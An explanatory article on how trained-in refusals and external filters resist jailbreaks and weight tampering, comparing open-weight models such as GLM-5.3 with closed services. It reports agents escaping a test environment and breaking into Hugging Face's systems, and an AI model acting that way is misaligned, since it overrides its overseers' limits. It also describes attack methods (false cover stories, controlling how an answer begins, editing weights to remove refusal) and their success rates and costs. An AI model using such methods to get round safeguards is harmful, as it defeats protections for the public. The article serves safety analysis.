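# Trained-in and external safeguards against jailbreaks in open-weight and closed AI models

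## What is a jailbreak, and where do a model's safeguards sit?

Large language models are the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers try to stop people from using them to cause serious harm, for example by building a biological weapon or breaking into a hospital's computers. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with a request its developer trained it to refuse, without changing the model.

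Developers put safeguards both in the model itself and in external filters. A trained-in safeguard is a tendency to refuse, or a lack of dangerous knowledge, that results from training. An external filter is a separate program or model that screens prompts or answers and can block them. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, is one that anyone can download, run and alter. Users can reach a closed model, such as Claude, only through its provider's service. People who download a model get its trained-in safeguards, but they are protected by an external filter only if they choose to run one.

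### How a model writes, and how it learns to refuse

A language model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units connected to each other. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and the largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion weights. They determine how the model responds to any text. The weights are learned in training rather than written by hand, and nobody can look through them for a list of forbidden topics.

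The model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network calculates a probability for each token in its vocabulary, based on the conversation so far. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The model produces refusals in the same way. After a dangerous request, tokens that begin a refusal are much more likely than tokens that begin a helpful reply. There is usually still a small chance of a helpful reply, so the same prompt can be refused one time and answered another.

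The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by an international group of researchers, describes the stages in which developers shape these probabilities. In pre-training, the model learns from billions or trillions of examples of text and other content over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model further on a chosen set of examples, which for safety include harmful requests paired with refusals. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), for instance, lists "demonstrations of correct refusal behaviors" among the training material.

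Training on examples alone teaches the model to imitate, so developers usually add a stage in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the better ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the answers, and training adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of answer more probable. Some developers use AI for some of the rating. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cautions that human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. Developers may also use adversarial training, in which the model learns to withstand attacks by training on ones found against it.

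Refusal training of this kind changes how the model tends to use its knowledge but leaves most of that knowledge in place. The developer can show the model only a sample of harmful requests, so the model has to generalise from them and may not refuse a request phrased unlike anything in the sample.

### A harmful request on its way through a closed service

A chatbot is more than a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with an interface, content processing and other components. Suppose someone asks such a system for help with a dangerous pathogen.

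The provider can first set limits based on who is asking. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the company's precautions for a model with strong hacking abilities, which include refusing a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher-risk. Other providers reserve some abilities for customers they have vetted.

The prompt then goes through an input filter. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes these filters as classifiers, which are AI models that the company has prompted or trained to detect particular kinds of violation. Several classifiers can run at once. The conversation can continue after a classifier detects a problem. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed flagged requests to an older, less capable model and notified the user.

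If the request gets through, it reaches the model with a system prompt, standing instructions that the provider places before the user's words. xAI's fixed system prompt for Grok 4 Fast restates the model's safety policy. Anthropic can also add instructions mid-conversation when a classifier flags, for example, a possible attempt to write malware.

The model's own refusal comes into play only at this point. It can stop most jailbreaks but not all of them. On OpenAI's jailbreak tests for hacking requests, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model starts to comply, an output filter can check the answer and block it.

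Monitoring continues after an exchange ends. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and models of similar ability for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests that look harmless individually. It can warn an account holder or close the account. OpenAI can block an individual user of another company's product and, after repeated violations, cut off the whole company.

Of these steps, only the model's refusal and any gap in its knowledge are built into the weights. The system prompt sits outside the model, but it works only because the model was trained to follow such instructions, and anyone who runs a downloaded model can change or remove it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) divides safeguards similarly, by how much control over the model's surroundings each one requires. Developers can remove dangerous knowledge and train refusals before release,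 but someone must keep operating filters and access rules.

Safeguards outside the weights can determine whether a developer considers a model safe to release. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public alongside Mythos 5, which went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 runs with some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic considered that version too dangerous for general release.

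A provider can also change external safeguards at any time without retraining the main model. After researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier within weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier was over 99% successful against that technique. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tested how models handle risky biology questions and found that scores shifted from one day to the next. SecureBio takes this as evidence that providers keep adjusting the systems around their models.

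*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, calls training the first line of defence but judges it not yet robust enough to prevent all misuse. The paper describes separate input and output monitors as standard for the most capable models. A monitor that reads text can add noticeable delay and computation.

### Jailbreaks, tampering and levels of access

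A jailbreak circumvents a model's safeguards but does not remove them, as the explainer *The Open-Weight Problem* notes in a footnote. The model will still refuse the next user who makes the same request in plain words.

Tampering means changing a model's weights or activations (the temporary numbers it computes while processing text) so that its safeguards fail. Someone who has altered the weights can ask for harmful help in plain words and share the altered copy with others. Tamper resistance is the effort it takes to undo a trained-in safeguard while keeping the model capable. A model could be hard to jailbreak but easy to tamper with, because jailbreaking and tampering require different kinds of access.

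| Level of access | What the person controls | Who has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing prompts | The user's side of the conversation | Any user of a chatbot | Jailbreaks |
| Controlling how the answer begins | The opening words of the model's own reply, which the model then continues | Users of some programming interfaces; anyone who runs the model | Jailbreaks |
| Fine-tuning through a provider | The examples for further training, while the provider runs the training and keeps the weights | Customers of providers that offer it | Tampering that the provider can inspect or refuse |
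| Holding the weights | Everything, including the weights and activations | Anyone who downloads an open-weight model | Jailbreaks and tampering without supervision |

An attacker who controls the beginning of a model's answer can make a refusal less likely. The model calculates each new token from all the text before it, including its own reply, so if the reply opens as though the model had agreed, it is more likely to continue that way. To refuse at that point, the model has to reverse course, which researchers call "recovery". Dombrowski and colleagues still class control over the beginning of an answer as an attack through inputs, because it doesn't change the weights or activations directly.

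The third level has features of both open and closed models. The customer changes how the model behaves without possessing it, and the provider can screen the training examples, test the result and apply its usual filters. OpenAI has separate safeguards for this kind of customisation. At the fourth level, nobody has the opportunity to screen, test or filter in this way. Holding the weights also helps with ordinary jailbreaks, because some attacks through inputs require direct access to the weights, as Dombrowski and colleagues note.

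### Measuring success and failure

Researchers usually measure the strength of an attack by its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which it obtains a harmful answer. This rate depends heavily on what counts as a harmful answer and on who or what judges it. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested one prompt-only attack on three open-weight models with 50 requests each. The attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96%) when every answer without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but in only 4 when another AI model judged whether the answers were specific and convincing. In a sample of answers from one of the models, more than half just repeated the request in English instead of answering it.

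A universal jailbreak is one that works across many harmful requests, and it worries providers most because an attacker who has found one can reuse it for new questions. Researchers define the term differently. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak universal if its success rate exceeds 75% in at least one area of misuse, such as chemical weapons. The testers in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a study of external filters, looked for an attack that drew answers to all eight of their target questions, with each answer about as detailed as an undefended model's. On a set of eight questions, an attack that got seven answers would meet the first standard but not the second, so "no universal jailbreak found" means somewhat different things in different reports. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

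Safeguards can also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. Both trained-in refusal and external filters can cause it. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of a filter called Jev, the filter blocked 24 harmless prompts and the model behind it refused another three. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests that it knows are probably benign, so that a disguised harmful request is less likely to get through. It calls this band the safety margin. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they covered nearly all of biology, including everyday questions about health. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a rewritten and retrained classifier cut biology-related switches to the less capable model by about 85%. Any comparison of safeguards needs to measure both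 over-refusals and successful jailbreaks, since a system could stop every jailbreak by refusing every request.

The number of tries matters as well. Suppose that an attack has a probability *p* of succeeding each time, and that each try is independent of the others. The probability that all *K* tries fail is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *K* times, so the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*K*</sup>.

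If *p*, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 10% in 10 tries, 50% in 69 tries, and 63% in 100 tries (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). Cutting *p* to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 tries to about 10%, but someone who makes 1,000 tries still has about a 63% chance.

Real attempts do not fit the formula exactly. If a 1% average arises because one request in a hundred always works and the rest never do, repeating them gains nothing. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better than the formula predicts. Nguyen and colleagues tested plain repetition, without a jailbreak, on Llama 2, a model from 2023. When they sent 50 harmful requests once each, none succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times with the same wording, their AI judge found a harmful answer to half of them. That result probably overstates the danger somewhat, because some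 of the answers were incoherent or off topic, and picking the worst of 100 answers gives the judge 100 chances to make a mistake. It still shows that a single refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. Bengio and colleagues report a similar pattern for deliberate attacks on major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. By the developers' own figures, attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time.

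The provider of a closed model can partly limit how many attempts an attacker gets, because it filters and records each one and can ban an account after a run of suspicious requests. Someone running a downloaded model can repeat a request as often as their hardware allows, with no one monitoring them. So the first question about a published model is which of its safeguards remain after download, and how long they last once people can alter the weights. The second question, which also applies to closed models, is how much resistance to jailbreaks training can provide without a filter to catch what the model fails to refuse.

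## What is left of the safeguards once anyone can download the weights?

In August 2026 Z.ai, a Chinese AI company also known as Zhipu AI, launched a model called GLM-5.3. In a news story about the launch, Baptista and Chen describe systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training that makes the model reject malicious tasks. People who use GLM-5.3 through Z.ai's own service get all of these protections. Two weeks after the launch, the company published the weights, and people who download them get only the refusal training.

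### What comes with the download

A download consists of the weights and the files needed to run them. Screening, record-keeping and account bans happen on the provider's computers, so the downloaded model comes without them and the downloader doesn't have to disable them. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) notes that nobody can revoke access to a model once it has been downloaded.

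Anyone who downloads the weights can add a filter, such as Llama Guard, which Meta publishes as a separate model. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on an open-weight model may want to run a filter like this to stop customers from misusing the chatbot. Firms that host open-weight models for paying users can do the same. The filter restrains people who use the model through someone else's system, but not whoever runs that system.

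The system prompt is also optional. Z.ai's page for *GLM-5.3* on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, does list the company's own licence. But a licence is a legal promise, and enforcing it depends on finding out who broke it.

Trained-in refusal, by contrast, works in every downloaded copy from the first prompt. In the blog post *Open weights, no brakes*, Vonk (2026), an advocate of running models on one's own machines, notes that GLM-5.3 refuses a plain request to attack a critical system. Gaps in the model's knowledge are also present in every copy.

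| Safeguard | Does it come with the download? | What must a downloader do to get rid of it? | Can the developer repair it later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks and bans | No | Nothing | Yes, on its own service |
| Filters on prompts and answers | No, unless the downloader adds them | Nothing | Yes, on its own service |
| Monitoring of conversations | No | Nothing | Yes, on its own service |
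| System prompt | No, or only as a suggested text | Write a different one | Yes, on its own service |
| Trained-in refusal | Yes | Jailbreak the model each time, or alter the weights once | Only in new versions |
| Missing knowledge | Yes | Supply the knowledge | Only in new versions |

Open weights also make safeguards harder to repair after release. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5, and the classifier protected the whole service as soon as the company switched it on. Z.ai could publish a version of GLM-5.3 with stronger refusals, but anyone who had the August weights could keep using them, and the people who most want weak refusals would have no reason to update. A jailbreak discovered a year after release will still work on the old copies, even if the developer understands it well by then. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has to prepare its refusals before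 release for attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Vonk sees the same permanence as a benefit to ordinary users, because nobody can take a local model away from them, raise its price or quietly change it.

### In what sense refusal is harder to remove

Someone who has downloaded a model can remove a filter for free. Removing trained-in refusal takes suitable hardware, some expertise and computing time, and the downloader then has to check that the model still works. Trained-in resistance is "harder to remove" only in this sense, and the phrase leaves open whether removal would cost a thousand dollars or a hundred million.

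Only one person also has to bear the cost of removing a trained-in safeguard. Once someone posts the altered weights online, everyone else can download them instead of the originals, with no more effort than it takes to leave out a filter. If the alteration costs $4,400 and 1,000 people use the result, the average cost is $4.40 per person. The safeguard stops people who lack the skill to remove it only as long as nobody shares an altered copy.

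A downloader may not need to remove the model's refusals, because they can also jailbreak the intact model, with unlimited tries and control over how each answer begins. Refusals are therefore only as hard to get past as the easier of the two methods for a given purpose. Someone who wants a single answer will probably try a jailbreak, while someone who wants thousands of answers, or wants to sell access, has more reason to remove the refusals.

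On a closed service the order is reversed. Users can try to overcome the model's refusals through their prompts, but they cannot switch off the provider's filters and can only try to get past them. Which kind of safeguard is harder to remove therefore depends on who holds the weights.

### How well GLM-5.3's refusals held

GLM-5.3 is a useful case because it is capable enough for its refusals to matter, and because another company has measured what it takes to defeat them. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build exploits (code that uses a flaw in a program to attack it) on its own. Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected defenders. Five months later Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who are testers at Anthropic, concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that a model with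 similar abilities was now available to anyone. According to Vonk's summary of their results, GLM-5.3 built complete exploits for known bugs in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, against 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview.

The testers then placed GLM-5.3 in a simulated world and tried to get it to carry out attacks there. They used three approaches, each requiring a different level of access. Fasano and colleagues report success rates between 64% and 100%. Vonk gives the rate for each approach, based on 50 runs each.

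| What the testers controlled | How often GLM-5.3 complied | Does Claude's programming interface offer this access? |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt, which gave a false cover story | 64% | Yes, but Claude refused |
| How the model's reasoning begins | 92% | No |
| The weights, which they edited to remove refusal | 100% | No |

A false cover story needed the least access of any attack, and its 64% success rate is in some ways the most damaging result. The attack requires no download or tampering, so its success reflects weak refusal training more than the openness of the weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had already found signs of this weakness in GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, whose safeguards allowed help with developing exploits.

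Openness accounts for the rest of the increase. Controlling the beginning of the reasoning, which leaves the weights unchanged, raised compliance from 32 runs in 50 to 46, too large a difference to attribute to chance. Editing the weights raised it to 50 in this test, but that further gain was small and could be chance. The edited model is more convenient, however, because users don't need a trick to make it comply.

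Fasano and colleagues report that the same attacks failed against "safeguarded" Claude models. This is a fair comparison of what an attacker can get from each product, but a poor one of trained-in refusal. Claude's service doesn't offer two of the three levels of access, and the result doesn't separate the model's own refusals from the effects of the filters around it.

According to Vonk, the edit took Anthropic about 2,200 GPU-hours (hours of work by one of the chips that run AI models) and cost only about $4,400. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need closer to 600 GPU-hours, or about $1,200. The edit reduced GLM-5.3's refusal rate on clearly harmful requests from over 90% to between 2% and 12%. The edited model still refused some of these requests, although it complied every time in the simulated attacks, because the two were separate tests.

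The edited model did no worse on science questions, which matters because an attacker would have little use for a model wrecked by tampering. Science questions only indirectly test hacking skill, though, so a small loss of that skill could go unnoticed.

Running GLM-5.3 also costs money. Vonk points out that its weights fill 141 files and need data-centre hardware, not a laptop. But anyone who can afford to run the model at length can probably afford another $1,200 to remove its refusal training.

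### The case for Z.ai, and Anthropic's interest in the matter

Anthropic's report describes GLM-5.3 as released "without meaningful safeguards", and Z.ai has some grounds to object. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company warned of the model's hacking ability at launch. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety and security controls, and meanwhile gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. One observer quoted by Baptista and Chen took this as a sign that Chinese companies are getting better at managing the risks of open weights. Vonk notes that Anthropic's report leaves out the two-week wait.

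Anthropic could still remove whatever Z.ai added to the model's refusals during the two-week delay. But the delay may also have helped partners find flaws that software makers could then fix, and those fixes remain even after someone strips the model's refusals. Anthropic gave defenders access to Mythos Preview for the same reason, and Fasano and colleagues credit them with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Those defenders had months to work, compared with two weeks for Z.ai's partners.

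Anthropic also has money at stake, because it sells access to closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Anthropic ends its report by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. Vonk thinks this request could be both sincere and convenient.

The reported cost and effect of editing the model are the easiest findings to trust, because anyone with the hardware can repeat the experiment on the same weights. Other people seem to have done so, since modified versions were online within days of the release. The conclusion that the safeguards were not "meaningful" is more a matter of judgement, and the comparison with Claude comes from the company that makes Claude.

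CAISI, which has less at stake than Anthropic in assessing the model, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models on a combined measure. On the same exploit-building benchmark that Anthropic used, CAISI's scores were 61.1% for GLM-5.3 and 100% for the best American model, according to Vonk. CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, whereas Anthropic counted only complete exploits, so the two sets of scores don't conflict. But they suggest that GLM-5.3's near-tie with Mythos Preview understates how far ahead the best closed models had moved by September.

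### Whether serious attacks followed

Some people who accept Anthropic's measurements doubt that cheap removal of refusals will lead to much harm. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, made this case in early October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights. He saw "little public evidence that much has changed", and argued that if an open-weight model with the abilities of Mythos Preview were a catastrophe, some of the catastrophe should have been visible by then. He also suggested that even an accidental release of Mythos itself in April would have sped up existing trends in hacking without changing their nature.

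A burst of critical vulnerability disclosures, which some people named "Black October", followed within weeks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, a follow-up from October 30, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier argument but admits to being nervous about it. Lambert now doubts that "fine" was the right word for what lies ahead and expects an expensive change in how the industry works with software.

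A month without news of attacks is weak evidence of safety, because victims may discover a break-in long after it happens, and investigators can seldom tell from the traces which model, if any, the attackers used. A disclosure doesn't show that an attack took place either, since it reports a flaw and may come from a defender who is getting it fixed. Lambert also stresses how much an attacker needs beyond a model's help. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from visitors using Firefox, but a real attacker would still have to get victims to visit the page.

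Fasano and colleagues measured whether refusals hold, while Lambert is arguing about how much harm follows if they fail, so both could be right. Refusals could do almost nothing to stop a determined attacker, yet the damage could stay limited because software companies patch quickly and attacks need more than an exploit. That reasoning would be less reassuring for biological weapons, because people can't be protected from a pathogen as quickly as software can be patched.

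Joshua Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, concedes that attackers can remove a model's safety training and then train it further for their own purposes, but still wants American companies to release open weights more aggressively. Saxe argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack, and that skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation without AI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, takes the opposite view. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article, quotes him as warning that such models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The article also reports that in July another open-weight model, Kimi K3, failed to reach the most severe outcome on any of 41 exploit-building tasks, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, reached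 it on 20 on average. Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 on the same benchmark, two months later, make Kimi K3's failure much less reassuring.

An incident from the summer supports Saxe's point about defenders. While OpenAI was testing its AI agents, they escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the technology site The Stack, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to respond to the attack because US government restrictions kept it from using Anthropic's newest Claude models. Once a model has been downloaded, no provider can stop either attackers or their victims from using it.

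### Altered copies in circulation

Altered models are easy to find. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in Transformer, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored", which indicate that someone has removed the safeguards. The figure shows how common the practice is but is a poor measure of the danger, because it can count several versions of the same model and includes models too weak to help with anything serious. It also predates GLM-5.3.

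GLM-5.3's weights came out at the end of August, and by the following Monday a startup was offering a commercial model based on them with the refusals removed, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The startup says the model keeps GLM-5.3's reasoning and programming skills. The model still won't write text about self-harm or child sexual abuse, which suggests that a company can drop most of the original developer's restrictions and choose a few of its own. It appears to be meant for developers who find the safeguards on models such as Fable 5 too cautious, so over-refusal helps create a market for models like this one.

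Someone who uploaded another altered GLM-5.3 to Hugging Face claims that it refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, which is within the 2% to 12% that Anthropic measured after its own edit. The two tests may have used quite different requests, but the similar results make it less likely that Anthropic's result depended on unusual skill.

Hugging Face could, in principle, remove some of these altered models. Its rules prohibit models designed to gain unauthorised access to computers or to write malicious code, and in early October it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose uploader had advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that others remained, including one by the same uploader, and the company did not answer questions about why it had removed only that one. The rule is hard to apply because it depends on what a model was designed to do. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops software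 for removing refusals, argues that an altered model simply answers questions and that this doesn't make it a tool for crime.

Removing altered models from a website does not affect copies people have already saved, and Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip out the safeguards themselves. He worries about mass distribution because it puts altered models in front of people who would never have managed to alter them. If he is right, takedowns can restore some of the protection that refusal training was supposed to give, but only against less capable or less persistent people.

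### Testing a model as if its refusals were already gone

A developer who expects people to remove a model's refusals can remove them first, in private, and decide whether to release the weights based on what the model can then do. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes testing its open-weight model gpt-oss this way. The researchers went beyond removing refusals and tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. For biology, they put together tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them with access to a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on "capture the flag" challenges, which involve breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

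Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", a level of dangerous ability in its safety framework, in both fields. If the most dangerous version of gpt-oss is weaker than o3, it also falls below that level. Compared with other open-weight models, gpt-oss might slightly increase what was possible in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

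A major advantage of this approach is that its conclusion doesn't depend on the model's refusals surviving. But it assumes that no attacker will do much better than the developer did. That seems a safe assumption for now, since few attackers have OpenAI's staff or computers. It is less safe over several years, because the weights will still be available as training methods improve and people connect old models to new tools.

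Comparing each release with other open-weight models can hide a large cumulative change, because each one looks acceptable if it adds only slightly to what people can already download. The models used for comparison also improve quickly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that recent open-weight models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.

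OpenAI's test covered one model. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, measured how much refusals hold back in models of different sizes. They compared five models from Meta's Llama 3 family, with between 1 billion and 405 billion weights, with versions from which they had removed the safeguards. They did this either by further training, for which 51 examples were enough, or by interfering with the activations linked to refusal.

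They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To measure willingness, they took the questions that a filter had labelled dangerous, rewrote them as open questions, and recorded how often each model answered. Multiplying the two gives what they call effective dangerous capability:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

The safety gap is this number after removal minus the same number before. In an invented example, a small model gets 30% of the questions right and a large one 80%, and both comply with 5% of dangerous requests before removal and 95% after. The small model's score rises from 0.015 to 0.285, a gap of 0.27. The large model's rises from 0.04 to 0.76, a gap of 0.72. Compliance rises equally in both models, but the large model's gap is bigger because it gets more of the questions right.

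Dombrowski and colleagues found this pattern in the real models. Accuracy rose with size, and compliance rose sharply in the versions without safeguards, so the gap widened as the models grew. A developer who publishes a larger model with the same refusal training relies more on a safeguard that is no more durable.

The measure is rough, particularly for small models. If each question offers four answers, random guessing scores 25%, so a model that knows nothing but always complies would get 0.25 instead of zero. Picking the right answer from a list also takes much less skill than guiding someone through laboratory work. The toolkit mainly uncovers what a model already knows, whereas OpenAI's training tried to add new skills, so the toolkit's scores are better read as a lower estimate of what a determined group could achieve.

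By OpenAI's reasoning, GLM-5.3 looks more dangerous than gpt-oss. The altered gpt-oss fell short of a model that OpenAI already considered below the danger threshold, while GLM-5.3 came close to one that Anthropic had judged too dangerous to release. Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3 a month after its weights were public, too late for the result to affect the decision to publish them.

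## Are open-weight models easier to jailbreak than closed ones?

Jailbreaks require only the ability to send prompts, so testers can try the same ones on open-weight and closed models. In most published comparisons, open-weight models have been easier to jailbreak than the best-defended closed services. But some closed models are just as easy to jailbreak, and testers have usually compared an open-weight model running alone with a closed model behind its provider's filters. The results are therefore better evidence of which products are easy to misuse than of whether open-weight models themselves refuse less reliably.

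### How long experts take to break a model

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests safeguards by posing as an attacker and looking for a universal jailbreak. By late 2025 it had found one for every system it had tested. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the answers it obtained this way were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

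Some systems, though, have become much harder to jailbreak. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert jailbroke the older one in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The newer one took more than seven hours and required a new attack, which AISI counts as about 40 times the effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

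Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's work, calls time a "pretty rough metric". The 10-minute result depended on a working attack that had already been published, and each time comes from a single system. AISI's attackers also improved as the defences did, so the increase to seven hours may understate how much the defences improved.

The difficulty of jailbreaking a model also depends on the subject. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Companies have built protections specifically for biology, and AISI suggests that a subject with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend without getting in the way of ordinary users. If someone tested an open-weight model on hacking and a closed one on biology, the result might mostly reflect the choice of subject. Difficulty also varies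 between providers, with some of their latest models taking about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

AISI found that open-weight models took much less time to break than well-defended closed models, but about as long as closed models from less careful providers. AISI partly attributes the gap with well-defended models to tampering, so some of it may not be due to jailbreaks.

AISI found only a weak relationship between a model's scientific ability and its robustness to jailbreaks. It used data from a public competition in which people attacked many models, and compared each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness (R² = 0.097). Davies attributes most of the progress in robustness to companies' deliberate investment in classifiers around the model and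 in extra training. If that is right, open-weight models won't become much harder to jailbreak just by catching up in ability.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

In July 2026, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* compared GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, with closed American models and other Chinese open-weight ones. Testers wrote 30 openly malicious hacking requests. They sent each one without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on that model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both ways, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It did worse on sensitive biology questions, where it complied more often than the American models but less often than the other Chinese ones.

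GLM-5.2's refusals largely disappeared when nobody stated a malicious purpose. CAISI gave it 10 tasks from ExploitBench, which tests exploit building on Chrome's JavaScript engine, and it never refused, although each task could run to 300 messages. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 also refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, a nonprofit, gave it in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it.

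An attacker doesn't need a jailbreak if the model accepts a request in plain words, so these results mainly concern which requests each product refuses. Developers can reasonably disagree about what to refuse, because security staff also build exploits to find out how serious a flaw is, and a model that refuses all such work is of little use to them.

As with Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3, it is unclear how many of the closed models' refusals came from the models themselves rather than from their providers' filters. CAISI used the American models through their providers' interfaces, with the filters on, but downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it without filters.

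For its tests of hacking ability, CAISI used versions of the American models with the providers' filters off and the refusal training still in place. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% on the full ExploitBench and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. CAISI doesn't report how often the models refused, but the American models must have attempted much of the work to score that well. So filters may explain much of the difference between GLM-5.2 and closed models on exploit-building, and training less of it.

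A joint test by UK AISI and CAISI gives similar evidence about Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack a simulated company network. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the network attack, and it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The agencies were measuring ability, so they ran the closed American models with their filters off. The most capable of these completed 28.5 steps on average, and whatever refusal training the closed models had evidently did not stop them either.

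### Closed models that break cheaply

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, shows the largest differences between closed models. Timm and colleagues assembled attacks from 67 building blocks, most of them adapted from public sources. They made 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester chose another 500. They tried the combinations on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and hacking threats. The cost below is an estimate of what an attacker with FAR.AI's tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search.

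| Closed model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 for hacking alone cost $24, according to FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). All four models are closed, so openness can't explain why one costs over 200 times as much to break as another. Newer versions aren't always safer, either. The expert's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four areas.

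The counts are probably too low. People who checked a sample of answers found that the automated judges had missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. If the misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would be counted as working on about 69%, below the 75% that FAR.AI requires of a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adjust to the model's responses, which they describe as more powerful but more expensive. The zeros for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 mean only that those models withstood a broad set of fairly simple attacks.

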